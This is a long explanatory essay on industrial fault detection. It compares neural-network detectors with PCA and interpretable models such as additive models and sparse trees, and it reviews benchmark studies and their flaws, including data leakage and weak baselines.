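A network is hard to read partly because of its size, but also because the effect of each number in it depends on the others. An engineer could check a list of 3,500 separate limits in a few days by taking them one at a time, but this method doesn't work for numbers that depend on each other.

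Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, trace much of the opacity of neural networks to interactions between inputs. They contrast networks with additive models, which have the form

score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each function *f* depends on one sensor, so an engineer can plot it and see whether it makes sense. But such a model can't represent whether the two thermometers on a pipe agree, because that requires a term for the pair. The 52 Tennessee Eastman variables form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 groups of three. A neural network can use any mixture of these, but it doesn't show which ones it uses.

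Raw signals make this worse, because a single vibration reading, like a single point on a crimp curve, means little to a person. Chen and colleagues compute summary quantities that are much easier to discuss. One measures the overall energy of the vibration, and another, kurtosis, rises when the signal contains sharp knocks, as it does when a tool chips. People can understand these inputs, although the network that combines them remains hard to follow.

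The decision is also spread over many parts. In the crimping forest, one joint can go through up to 3,000 simple comparisons. If the trees vote 110 to 40, removing any one of them would not change the verdict, so an engineer could not find the reason for it in any one part of the forest.

Even the individual units of a neural network may lack a clear role. Seet and colleagues describe superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit may help encode several unrelated things. An engineer who found a unit that responded to a sticking valve could not assume that it responded only to that. Seet and colleagues regard superposition as an expected result of training densely connected networks, and so as something that a more careful developer could not easily avoid.

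Vendor secrecy is a separate problem, and a factory can solve it in the purchase contract. Anyone can download MOMENT, a family of neural networks for time series, but access to the roughly 35 million numbers in its small version doesn't make its decisions any easier to follow.

### What opacity costs a plant

Suppose a detector raises an alarm and the maintenance crew finds nothing wrong. If the detector is a limit on a gauge reading, an engineer can check the gauge, conclude that the limit is too tight and move it, knowing exactly which future alarms will disappear. A neural network has no single setting to correct. The engineer can raise its alarm threshold, which makes it less sensitive to every fault, or retrain it and hope the new version doesn't make the same mistake. If the false alarms continue and nobody can find out why, operators will probably start to ignore the true ones too.

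An opaque model can also rely on a shortcut, a pattern that separates the classes in the training data but has nothing to do with the fault. Suppose researchers make all their good crimps in the morning and all their faulty ones in the afternoon, when the press has warmed up and its force readings are slightly lower. A classifier could score almost perfectly by detecting a warm press, and it would score just as well on test joints from the same two sessions. An engineer who read the rule "reject if the whole curve is a little low" would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but in a forest the same rule would be scattered over thousands of branches.

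It is also hard to tell where the model stops being valid. A random forest's thresholds all lie within the range of its training data, so it treats a force reading ten times larger than any in that data the same as the largest one, and returns an ordinary-looking vote. Neural networks don't level off in this way, but they also return a number for any input. A plant can separately check that every sensor is within its training range, but this would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, which the learned detector was bought to catch.

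### Learned detectors go out of date too

Fitting past data better doesn't protect a detector from changes in the plant. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) gives an illustrative example of a factory that changes its raw material supplier. The new material has a slightly different specification and puts a higher load on the machine, and the model's output becomes misleading. The relation between the sensor readings and what the model predicts has changed, which engineers call concept drift. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (2021) warns that models can fail silently under such conditions, because their output still looks normal when it is wrong.

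Drift is common in production data. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) studied models that estimate the quality of semiconductor wafers from sensor data, so that the factory doesn't have to measure every wafer. Some sensor readings rose gradually, and the quality values went from mostly low in the early months to mostly high in the later ones. Ageing equipment causes gradual changes like these, and maintenance or a process adjustment can cause sudden ones.

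The loss of performance can be severe. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) used machining data from the German manufacturer Bosch, split into five chronological sets. A model built on old data had an F1 score of 0.89 on the first set, but between 0.025 and 0.49 on the later ones.

A network updated only on new data tends to get worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Storing all the sensor data and retraining on it is often infeasible in high-volume production because the machines generate too much. Continual learning methods update a model from a stream of new data while limiting forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested such methods on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations kept entering production while old ones continued, so the model had to work on both.

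The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that still work if the predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared this approach with alternatives that included further training on new data alone, models that update with each new observation, methods that adapt a model from one setting to another, and a separate model for every configuration. Continual learning predicted better, and indicators of maintenance cost were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives.

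The alternatives were all learned models too, so the 40% measures how much a factory can lose by updating a learned detector badly, not how much it would save by replacing a conventional monitor with one. The test is still far more realistic than a simulated plant with one operating condition, because it covers five years and 25 configurations.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to update a network without keeping the old data. Training by gradient descent, the standard method, pushes a network towards a boundary that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. The paper's method reconstructs approximate versions of the old training examples from the weights of such a network and mixes them with the new data. The paper reports large gains on public data sets and on precision machining at Bosch. The weights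 evidently preserve much information about the old training data, even though no engineer could read it there.

Opacity is also a bigger problem when a detector is updated often. When an engineer changes a limit, everyone can see the old value and the new one. After a network updates itself on a new product, nearly all its weights may be different, and the only practical way to find out how its behaviour has changed is to test it again.

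### Pretrained models and language models

Pretrained time-series models, also called time-series foundation models, are meant to work on any machine from the start, which would avoid much of this fitting and refitting. Developers train them on large collections of data from many sources, and a plant can then use them on its own sensor data with no further training (zero-shot use).

Wen and Chen compared three of these models with small models fitted to healthy data from the target machines. In the first task, the detector had to recognise when a simulated jet engine, one of 100, was within 30 operating cycles of failure. The second task used sound recordings of factory pumps, and the third used the building meters with artificial faults. They reported two measures that don't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a faulty example gets a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing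 gives 0.5. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and guessing gives the share of faulty examples, which is about 0.17 for the engines and 0.5 for the pumps.

| Task | Small fitted model | AUROC | AUPRC | Pretrained model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Autoencoder | 0.957 | 0.896 | MOMENT | 0.731 | 0.308 |
| Pump sounds | One-class support vector machine | 0.694 | 0.728 | MOMENT | 0.550 | 0.589 |
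| Building meters | Boosted decision trees | 0.704 | 0.164 | TimesFM | 0.724 | 0.158 |

The fitted models did clearly better on the first two tasks, and the third was close to a tie. MOMENT was 10,000 times as large as the autoencoder that beat it on the engines, and took 13.4 milliseconds to assess one window, compared with the autoencoder's 0.3. The delay would matter in few plants, but the extra size did not improve accuracy. Wen and Chen used small versions of the pretrained models and did not train them further, so larger or fine-tuned ones might do better.

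Other results are more favourable. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents TimeRCD, a model pretrained specifically to detect anomalies. Its developers scored it by four measures on each of 16 data sets, which gives 64 comparisons. TimeRCD came first among pretrained models in 38 of them, and first in 35 when compared with methods trained on the target data. Pretraining for the right task may therefore matter more than pretraining itself. Even so, the variance of the signal over a moving window, which an engineer could compute in a spreadsheet, stayed competitive on several of the data sets.

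General-purpose language models have had less success with raw sensor data. *RATFM* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the readings as text, and it detected anomalies less well than pretrained time-series models. The paper suggests that GPT-4o struggled to find patterns in long strings of numbers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current language models. The study mainly proposed giving a pretrained time-series model a similar past example during forecasting, which beat zero-shot use on every measure.

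Researchers have since found other uses for language models in fault detection. Chen and colleagues cite several projects that fine-tune them on sensor data to classify faults directly. In their own system, the recurrent network classifies the tool wear, and a language model writes up the result for the machinist without ever receiving the vibration signal. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tests language-model agents that build the detector in an engineer's place. The plant would then run the model the agent built, which could be a neural network or a short list of limits.

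## How much accuracy do complex detectors add in a fair test?

The usual evidence that neural networks detect more faults is a results table in a paper that proposes a new network. The table compares the new network's score with those of older methods, often copied from other papers, and the new network's score is nearly always the highest. Even an honest table can be weak evidence of how much accuracy the network adds, because the methods may have had different data, more or less careful tuning, or different scoring rules.

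### What a fair test has to hold equal

A fair test gives both detectors the same data, including the same fault labels. A classifier trained on hundreds of examples of a fault will usually beat a monitor trained only on healthy operation, but the difference is mostly due to the labels. A plant with no labelled faults can't get that gain. Both detectors should also receive the same number of consecutive readings at once. A network that takes in three readings at once can detect a trend that a PCA monitor given one reading at a time will miss, so it should be compared with dynamic PCA, which also uses several consecutive readings.

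Equal tuning is harder to check. Researchers who propose a network may try dozens of designs before settling on one, then fit PCA once with a textbook setting. A fair test also requires tuning without looking at the test data, because the best test score among many designs is partly due to luck.

The test data should come from machines or runs that were not used to train the detector. Otherwise the detector can score well by recognising the particular machine, a problem called data leakage. This mistake is easy to make with the motor-bearing recordings published by Case Western Reserve University, a standard test set for rotating machinery. Each recording comes from one bearing, and researchers usually split it into many short segments to get enough examples. If they assign those segments to the training and test sets at random, nearly every test segment has a close neighbour from the same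 recording in the training set. A network can then learn the peculiarities of that bearing and its mounting, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect the same fault in another bearing. Splitting the data by motor load doesn't solve this, since the same faulty bearings ran at several loads.

The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy. Some studies credit a detector with catching every reading in a fault if it flags just one of them. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random would flag at least one reading in 99.4% of faults that last 100 readings. If a tenth of all readings are faulty, this rule gives it a recall of 99.4%, a precision of about 69% and an F1 score of 0.81. Its F1 score is 0.07 when each reading is scored separately.

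A fair test should therefore include a detector that nobody would install. The simplest one raises an alarm at every reading. It catches every fault, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of readings that are faulty, *p*. Its F1 score is

2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

If one reading in 1,000 is faulty, a detector that flags every reading as faulty has an F1 score of 0.002, and any detector with some skill will beat it. If half the readings are faulty, as in the crimping test, its score is 0.67.

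### A network that nobody trained

A 2023 comparison of deep methods on the Tennessee Eastman Process shows why accuracy scores need a baseline. Hartung and colleagues tested 27 methods, limited each to 24 hours of training and evaluation, and reported F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.97. They deliberately left one of the 27, an autoencoder, untrained with random initial weights. It scored 0.933 and came 13th, and 14 trained networks did no better.

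Seven of those trained networks had the same score as the untrained one to four decimal places, 0.9333. Networks with such different designs would be unlikely to agree so closely if each were judging thousands of readings separately. Probably all eight flagged every reading. By the formula above, that would give 0.9333 if 87.5% of the readings counted as faulty. The paper doesn't report the share, but 87.5% is plausible for a test made up mostly of faulty runs.

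The benefit of training is slightly larger when measured by AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The untrained network scored 0.979 and the best trained one 0.991. An untrained autoencoder can do well because its output has little to do with its input, so its error is large whenever a reading is far from average. It therefore acts as a crude limit on the size of the deviation, which works almost as well as a trained network on this simulator.

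Hartung and colleagues tested no classical methods, writing that machine learning without deep networks is "not adequate" for data of this kind. Their comparison therefore ranks deep networks against one another but doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and classical methods. They also tuned each network on part of the labelled test data, which a plant without recorded faults could not do.

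### What the labels are worth

In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) compared a neural network with classical monitors on the same simulator. They averaged the detection rate (recall, the share of faulty readings flagged) over 17 faults.

| Method | Training data | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, *T*² | Healthy running | 61.8% |
| PCA, SPE | Healthy running | 74.7% |
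| Dynamic PCA, *T*² | Healthy running | 72.4% |
| Independent component analysis, best version | Healthy running | 91.7% |
| Neural network, first version | Healthy running and labelled faults | 91.6% |
| Neural network, final version | Healthy running and labelled faults | 96.4% |

The final network's gain over PCA is at least 22 percentage points. But the network was trained on 480 labelled readings of each of the 17 faults it was tested on, while PCA was fitted without any fault data. Agarwal and colleagues also took the PCA figures from a 2016 paper, so the two methods didn't share a tuning procedure.

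The classical methods differ more from each other than the best of them differs from the network. Independent component analysis (ICA) resembles PCA but looks for combinations of sensors that are independent of one another, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. Each component is still a weighted sum of sensor readings. Without any labelled faults, ICA did as well as the first version of the network, which used all 52 variables.

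The network became more accurate than the other methods after Agarwal and colleagues dropped the variables that contributed least to its decisions and added two earlier readings of each remaining variable. Some of that improvement may be leakage, because they write in one place that they used the training data to decide which variables to drop, and in another that they used the test data. They also left out three of the simulator's 20 faults, which earlier studies had found nearly impossible to detect. This is common practice, but it raises every method's average.

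*Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Tennessee Eastman Process with Deep Autoencoder* (2023) compares two detectors that use no fault labels. Xiao, Kordon and Sen trained an autoencoder and a PCA monitor on healthy data only and tested both on 21 faults, including the three very hard ones. Averaging their results across the faults gives a detection rate of 77% for the autoencoder, 67% for the PCA monitor's SPE statistic and 54% for its *T*² statistic. The autoencoder also raised fewer false alarms, on about 2.5% of healthy readings against 5% for SPE. Over the 17 faults that Agarwal and colleagues used, the autoencoder averages 92% and SPE 79%. The autoencoder's lead without labels is therefore about 13 points, compared with the 22-point lead in Agarwal and colleagues' study, although figures from two papers are only roughly comparable.

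Five of the 21 faults account for the whole of that lead. On the other 16, the autoencoder and SPE are level on average. ICA appears to catch the same five:

| Fault on the simulator | PCA, SPE (Xiao) | Autoencoder (Xiao) | ICA (Agarwal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, condenser cooling water temperature | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10, temperature of one feed | 37% | 78% | 82% |
| 16, heat transfer in the stripper | 32% | 77% | 78% |
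| 19, sticking valves | 35% | 76% | 80% |
| 20, unknown cause | 53% | 68% | 91% |

In fault 5, the PCA monitor raises an alarm at first and then stops, because the control system brings most variables back to their usual values. The autoencoder keeps flagging the fault to the end. Xiao and colleagues say this is because the network can represent curved relations between sensors. That explanation is doubtful if a method built from weighted sums can also flag every reading of the fault. The autoencoder's advantage seems to be mostly over PCA, not over weighted-sum methods in general.

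Their test was also slightly uneven in other ways. The autoencoder received three consecutive readings at a time (156 numbers), while PCA received one reading. Xiao and colleagues tried several sizes and types of network before choosing one, but for PCA they report only that they kept nine components.

They also measured how long each method took to raise an alarm. SPE flagged fault 21, a valve stuck in position, after 36 minutes, while the autoencoder took 819. This gap is weak evidence that PCA detects the fault faster, because SPE was also flagging 8.1% of the healthy readings in that test. With one reading every three minutes, that rate would produce a false alarm by chance about every 37 minutes.

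### Thirty detectors on a real distillation plant

A better test needs a real plant. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small distillation plant, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at the Technical University of Munich's campus in Straubing. The plant can process about five tonnes a year and records values from its 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds. It ran separately with plain water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a mixture containing poly(oxymethylene) ethers (OME).

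The faults included clogging, overheating, an unstable liquid level, broken instruments, poor pressure control and operators' mistakes. Some happened during routine running, and the researchers deliberately caused the other kinds. They recorded when they introduced each fault, when it first became visible in the data and when the plant returned to normal, so the labels are much better than a plant log would provide.

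Of the 30 methods, 26 used deep learning and 4 were classical, including PCA. All used the same data, prepared the same way, and had the same 24-hour limit on running time. The researchers scored how much the intervals each method flagged overlapped with the intervals in which the plant was faulty, so a single chance detection did not earn full credit.

The average F1 score was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman Process and 0.532 on the real plant. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to the real plant's gradual faults, sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator, and a control system that partly hides the disturbance. These are good reasons, but part of the drop probably comes from how the data are labelled. In the simulator data, every reading in a faulty run counts as faulty. In one such run, plotted in the study's supplementary file, the pressure doesn't move until about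 reading 170. With labels like these, a useless detector that is always in alarm scores very well. On the real plant, faults fill between 25% and 41% of the test data, so the same detector scores much lower.

| | Butanol | OME | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deep method, F1 | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
| Best classical method, F1, as published | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.433 |
| Share of test readings that are faulty | 41% | 36% | 25% |
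| Alarm at every reading, F1 = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The last row is calculated from the published shares and does not appear in the study. It is approximate because the study's interval-based F1 score penalises an alarm that spans several faults, so a constant alarm would probably score somewhat lower on that measure.

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep methods "consistently outperform shallow baselines" on real data. The best deep method does come first in all three columns, but it is less certain how large its lead is, or how much that lead would help a plant that has to pick one detector.

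The published comparison uses one classical method, WMD-AD, on all three data sets, but takes the best deep network for each. *Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, by Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, lists the scores for every method. The best classical score on water was 0.463, by PCA, which reduces the deep networks' lead there from 0.098 to 0.068. Choosing the best method of each type for each data set gives averages of 0.624 for deep networks and 0.572 for classical methods. Using a single method of each type throughout gives 0.590 and 0.562, and the lead falls to 0.028.

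The comparison also sets the best of 26 against the best of 4. If all 30 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a deep one would still come first on a given data set 26 times out of 30. The best of 26 would also tend to beat the best of 4 by almost one standard deviation of the scores, which is roughly 0.03 on each of these data sets if one ignores two networks that failed badly. The actual leads are 0.036 on butanol, 0.052 on OME and 0.068 on water. Luck could easily explain the butanol result. It is a less comfortable explanation for the other two, so there is probably a real advantage, of a few hundredths. (This is a rough calculation, because many of the networks are close relatives and don't count as independent attempts.)

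The deep methods had no advantage on average, with the 26 of them scoring 0.529 across the three data sets and the four classical methods scoring 0.548. Without the two failures, the deep average rises to 0.550, about the same as the classical average.

Engineers can get the best score of the 26 networks only if they know in advance which one to choose, and the results give them little guidance. The network that came first on both butanol and water, which forecasts the next readings with an LSTM, came 28th of 30 on OME, behind all four classical methods. It also came 28th on the Tennessee Eastman Process simulator. The best deep method on the simulator, a variant of the autoencoder that learns a probability distribution, averaged 0.561 on the real plant, while PCA, the best classical method on the simulator, averaged 0.545. WMD-AD, which ranked 26th on the simulator, did just as well on the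 real plant as that deep method.

Which methods come out ahead depends on the measure. By AUPRC, the classical methods averaged 0.384 over the three data sets, higher than every family of deep methods, whose averages ranged from 0.348 to 0.364. The best deep method and the best classical method tied at 0.405.

Guessing would get an AUPRC of about 0.41 on the butanol data, and only one of the 30 methods, WMD-AD, did better. On the water data, guessing would get about 0.25, and nine methods did better: three of the four classical ones and six of the 26 networks. These baselines are approximate for the same reason as the F1 yardstick, but on both data sets most of the detectors seem to have been little better than guessing at telling faulty readings from healthy ones. Sixteen of the 30 methods had F1 scores between 0.428 and 0.438 on water, similar to the cluster at 0.9333 on the simulator,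 and many of them may have flagged nearly every reading. On OME, the third data set, all 30 methods did better than guessing.

Faulty readings in the training data may explain part of the difficulty. They made up 20% of the training readings for water and 24% for butanol, compared with 4% for OME. A detector that learns from contaminated data can learn to treat some faults as normal, as Ji and Sun warned for conventional monitors. With only three data sets, though, the pattern could be a coincidence.

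A butanol plant has no good option when the choice is between scores of 0.624 and 0.588, since a constant alarm scores about 0.58. Hartung and colleagues argue that deep methods have more room to improve because the classical ones have largely reached their limit. They may be right, but that is a forecast. The study also doesn't show how well the best readable model would do. Its four classical methods served as baselines that need little computation, and it included no learned models designed for people to read, such as additive models or short lists of rules.

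### Leaks and fouled screens at two power stations

In the experience of engineers at the Danish energy company Ørsted, who maintain monitoring models for power-plant machinery, complicated models brought too little benefit to be worth the trouble. Hansen, Kulahci and Friis Nielsen (2022) tested this in *Statistical process control versus deep learning for predictive maintenance of power plant process data*. They compared a classical statistical monitor with a standard autoencoder and two more experimental networks, which they picked because they seemed particularly well suited to the job.

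The test used the Tennessee Eastman Process and then data from two boiler feedwater pumps at a large Danish plant that produces heat and electricity. Each method had to detect six past leaks in the pumps as they grew. In the preliminary results, all the models performed about equally well on both data sets, but they differed in particular strengths, such as how quickly they reacted to certain kinds of fault.

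This test is useful because the faults were real and the researchers scored every method with the same combination of measures. But with only six leaks, one extra detection changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points, so the test could reveal a large advantage for the networks but would easily miss one of a few points. The result is consistent with the small advantage in the distillation results but adds little precision.

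The best evidence for a network in these studies comes from the Hope Creek nuclear power station in New Jersey, where debris gradually blocks the screens on the cooling-water pumps. *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* (Ifeanyi and Coble, 2025) compares PCA, an autoencoder, and a one-class network that scores data by their distance from a central point as ways to detect this blockage. Each example covered ten days of hourly readings from 69 signals. Of the 30 examples from January to May 2014, 7 were faulty, as were 4 of the 22 from the same months of 2018.

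All three methods did extremely well when trained and tested within one year. When Ifeanyi and Coble pooled the two years, PCA misclassified one healthy and one faulty example, and the networks made no errors. These scores are probably inflated. Five months contain only 15 separate ten-day periods, so 30 examples from one spring must overlap, and an ordinary random split would put many of the same hours into both the training and the test set. Each faulty example also runs from five days before the maintenance work to five days after it, so a detector could succeed by detecting that someone had stopped the pump and cleaned the screen, which the staff would already know.

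Training on data from 2014 and testing on data from 2018 removes the overlap. It is also closer to what a plant needs, since operating conditions had changed in between. PCA did worst in this test. The autoencoder recognised most of the healthy examples but struggled with the faulty ones. The centre-based network classified every example correctly, but only after Ifeanyi and Coble had adjusted its alarm threshold. They mention no such adjustment for the other two methods, which might also have improved with one. An engineer at a plant would also have to set the new threshold without knowing which examples were faulty. The result suggests that one kind of network coped better with four years of change, but the test included only four faulty examples.

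## Can a detector be interpretable by design and equally accurate?

The tests so far compared neural networks with classical statistics. They left out the most important alternative, models that learn from data but are still simple enough for an engineer to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and the leading advocate of such models, argues that on many kinds of data they are no less accurate than more complex ones.

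### Why Rudin calls the trade-off a myth

In the 2018 paper, Rudin denies that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, which is a narrower claim than the word "myth" suggests. Rudin bases this mainly on data with meaningful features, such as a temperature or a count of past repairs. On such data, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) or a short list of rules often does about as well as a random forest or a deep network. Tuning one algorithm can change its score more than switching to another algorithm would.

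Her second argument is that benchmarks compare algorithms once on fixed data, whereas an analyst in a real project fits a model, looks at how it works, finds mistakes in the data and fits it again. A readable model makes those mistakes easier to find, so it may end up more accurate than a black box that was more accurate at first.

Rudin's main example is the maintenance of New York City's power grid, which she began working on in 2007. The task was to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The data included cable records from the late nineteenth century and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that boosting, which adds many small trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, did no better than logistic regression.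 Power engineers could discuss the logistic models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem.

This is good evidence that readable models help people clean up bad data, but weaker evidence about the accuracy gap, because a black box trained on the corrected data would also benefit. Rudin reports that the team's most accurate predictors were sparse models with features built during the project, but she advocates for interpretable models and is describing her own project.

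### Many equally good models

Rudin also has a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people describe the same killing differently. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in some class for which

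error of *f* ≤ error of the best model + θ

If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain why a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best, probably includes a simple model. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a small distance δ, where distance measures how much the two differ as functions. For example, a short decision tree can roughly copy a deeper one. If the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius δ, it must also contain the simple model closest to the ball's centre. If it contains ten separate balls of that size, it includes at least ten simple models.

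In one example using loan records, seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. Each method's accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to the next. A readable additive model scored highest, and a single tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

Noise enlarges the Rashomon set. In this argument, noise means that the inputs don't fully determine the label. Two pumps with identical readings may fail at different times, or a technician may enter the wrong fault code. If each label flips at random with probability ρ, a model whose true error rate is *e* will appear to have an error rate of

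ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, two models with true error rates of 2% and 5% appear to have error rates of 11.6% and 14%, so the gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. The measurements also become less precise. On 500 test parts, the standard error of the better model's measured error rate rises from 0.6 points to 1.4.

Semenova and colleagues prove that label noise increases this variance, and follow the consequences in four steps:

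1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable.
2. A model that fits the training data well is then more likely to disappoint on new data.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation (repeated tests on data held back from training) and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best, which makes it likelier that an even simpler one will do.

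They prove the fourth step only for decision trees, under some assumptions, and support it with experiments on 19 data sets.

Whether the tie between simple and complicated models is real depends on the source of the noise. If failures depend partly on chance, the tie is real because no model can predict the chance part. If the noise comes from mistakes in the maintenance log, the bad labels only make the difference between the models harder to see. The two models above still have true error rates of 2% and 5%, and the plant would suffer the second model's extra errors in service.

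### Does the argument cover vibration and force signals?

In the 2025 paper, Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Object recognition is not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate such tasks. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines every label exactly.

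Fault detection includes both kinds of problem. Predicting whether a pump will fail next month is noisy, much like predicting manhole fires. Deciding whether a crimped joint has a missing strand is closer to recognising a chair, because the strand is either there or not and the detector's input is a raw signal, as an image is. Rudin does not discuss force or vibration signals, but by her criteria a neural network could have a real advantage on them. The result from New York's manholes is a poor guide to such signals.

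Simple models can still do well on data without noise if the classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a well-known set of handwritten digits that almost any method can classify. A badly damaged bearing may be just as easy to recognise. This would fit the simulator results, where PCA and an autoencoder tied on all but five faults.

### Adding up curves

For continuous measurements, one of the strongest readable models is the additive model described earlier, which adds up one curve per sensor. The Explainable Boosting Machine, part of a software toolkit presented in *InterpretML* (2019), also allows terms for pairs of sensors:

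*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

In a fault detector, *y* is 1 for a fault and 0 for a healthy machine, so E[*y*] is the probability *p* of a fault. The link function *g* converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each *fⱼ* is a shape function, the curve for one sensor, and each *fᵢⱼ* is an optional term for a pair of sensors.

The training algorithm fits a small tree to the remaining error using only the first sensor, then adds a small fraction of the result to that sensor's curve. It does the same for each of the other sensors in turn and repeats the cycle many times. The order of the sensors doesn't matter because each step is tiny.

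Suppose an additive model monitors a pump on which one reading in 1,000 precedes a failure. For one reading, with invented numbers, it might compute:

| Term | Reading | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, β₀ | | −6.9 |
| Vibration | 7 mm/s | +3.2 |
| Bearing temperature | 85 °C | +2.1 |
| Motor load | 60% | +0.3 |
| Total | | −1.3 |

A total of −1.3 corresponds to a probability of 21%. The model computes this total by adding the three contributions, so the engineer doesn't need a separate method to estimate them.

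The curves can also expose mistakes. Suppose the vibration curve rises up to 10 mm/s and then falls, wrongly implying that stronger vibration lowers the risk of failure. This is probably because operators always stopped a pump at that point, so the records contain no failures there. An engineer who sees the curve can force it to keep rising. Rudin and colleagues describe GAM Changer, an interactive tool for editing curves in this way.

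A pair term can represent whether two thermometers on a pipe agree. An engineer can view it as a heat map with one thermometer on each axis. The risk is low along the diagonal and high in the corners where the readings conflict. A model with a few such maps is still readable. With 52 sensors and dozens of maps, people could check each map but would struggle to keep the whole model in mind.

### Short trees, rules and stored examples

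Decision trees handle combinations of conditions more naturally. CART, the standard algorithm from 1984, chooses the best first question, then the best next question in each branch, and never goes back to replace a poor choice. Newer algorithms apply the interpretability penalty described earlier to the whole tree, with a fixed penalty for each leaf. If that penalty is 0.01, a tree gains a leaf only if the leaf corrects at least 1% of the training examples, or ten joints in 1,000. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small classic data set called Monk 2. CART's tree had 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4%, while the tree from GOSDT, a newer algorithm, had 9 leaves and an accuracy of 73.2%. Breiman's trees in 2001 all came from the older method, so his comparison may have understated how accurate a single tree can be.

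The search takes a lot of computation because these algorithms generally need yes-or-no inputs, so every possible threshold on every sensor becomes a separate input. If each of 52 sensors has 500 distinct readings, there are 25,948 inputs. In 2021 the best algorithms could handle thousands of examples and tens of inputs in about ten minutes. A later shortcut takes its candidate thresholds from a boosted-tree model, so an analyst can use a black-box model to help build a readable one that replaces it.

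A rule set raises an alarm if any of its rules is true, such as "vibration above 7 mm/s and bearing above 80 °C" or "flow below 20% and motor current above 90%". Rudin points out that even if a model has hundreds of rules, one true rule is a complete reason for its decision. This would suit an operator facing an alarm, though a safety assessor would still have to read all the rules. Engineers can also require a consistent trend, so that more vibration, for example, never lowers the estimated risk. Maged and colleagues describe a boosting method with this constraint. Its developers tested it on simulations and on real induction motor failures.

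Some algorithms can list every tree in the Rashomon set. One of them, TreeFARMS, produced the 1,365 best sparse trees for a criminal-justice data set, and users could browse them. A plant could use such a list to find an accurate tree that avoids a thermometer known to drift. However, if equally accurate trees use different sensors, the sensors in any one tree are poor evidence about the root cause.

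Prototype networks are meant for raw data. During training, the network selects parts of the training examples as prototypes of each class. It then classifies a new example using a weighted sum of the similarities between the example's parts and the prototypes. Rudin reports that such networks recognised images about as accurately as the black boxes they were derived from. On a crimping press, the operator might see the compression section of the latest curve beside a stored curve from a joint with a missing strand.

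An operator could check that comparison by eye, which is easier than interpreting 500 attribution numbers. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that measure may be as hard to understand as the workings of any other neural network. These models are therefore only partly interpretable by design, because a person can see which curves matched but may not know why the network treated them as alike.

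### Features with a physical meaning

Engineers can often avoid the difficulty with raw signals by computing physical quantities first. Rolling bearings are the classic case. If the outer ring has a damaged spot, each passing ball strikes it, and the number of knocks per second is

(*n* ÷ 2) × *s* × (1 − (*d* ÷ *D*) cos φ)

Here *n* is the number of balls, *s* the shaft speed in turns per second, *d* the diameter of a ball, *D* the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ the angle at which the balls press on the rings. For damage on the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus. If a bearing has nine balls, a *d* ÷ *D* of 0.2 and an angle of zero, and its shaft turns 30 times a second, outer-ring damage causes 108 knocks a second and inner-ring damage causes 162.

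A monitor can measure the strength of the vibration's repeating knocks at those two frequencies and apply a limit to each. This reduces a vibration record, which may contain thousands of readings, to two numbers that an engineer understands. An alarm also shows which ring is damaged, which an attribution over raw readings would not do directly. If the shaft slows to 20 turns a second, the formula gives 72 Hz for the first frequency, so the monitor needs no new training data for that speed.

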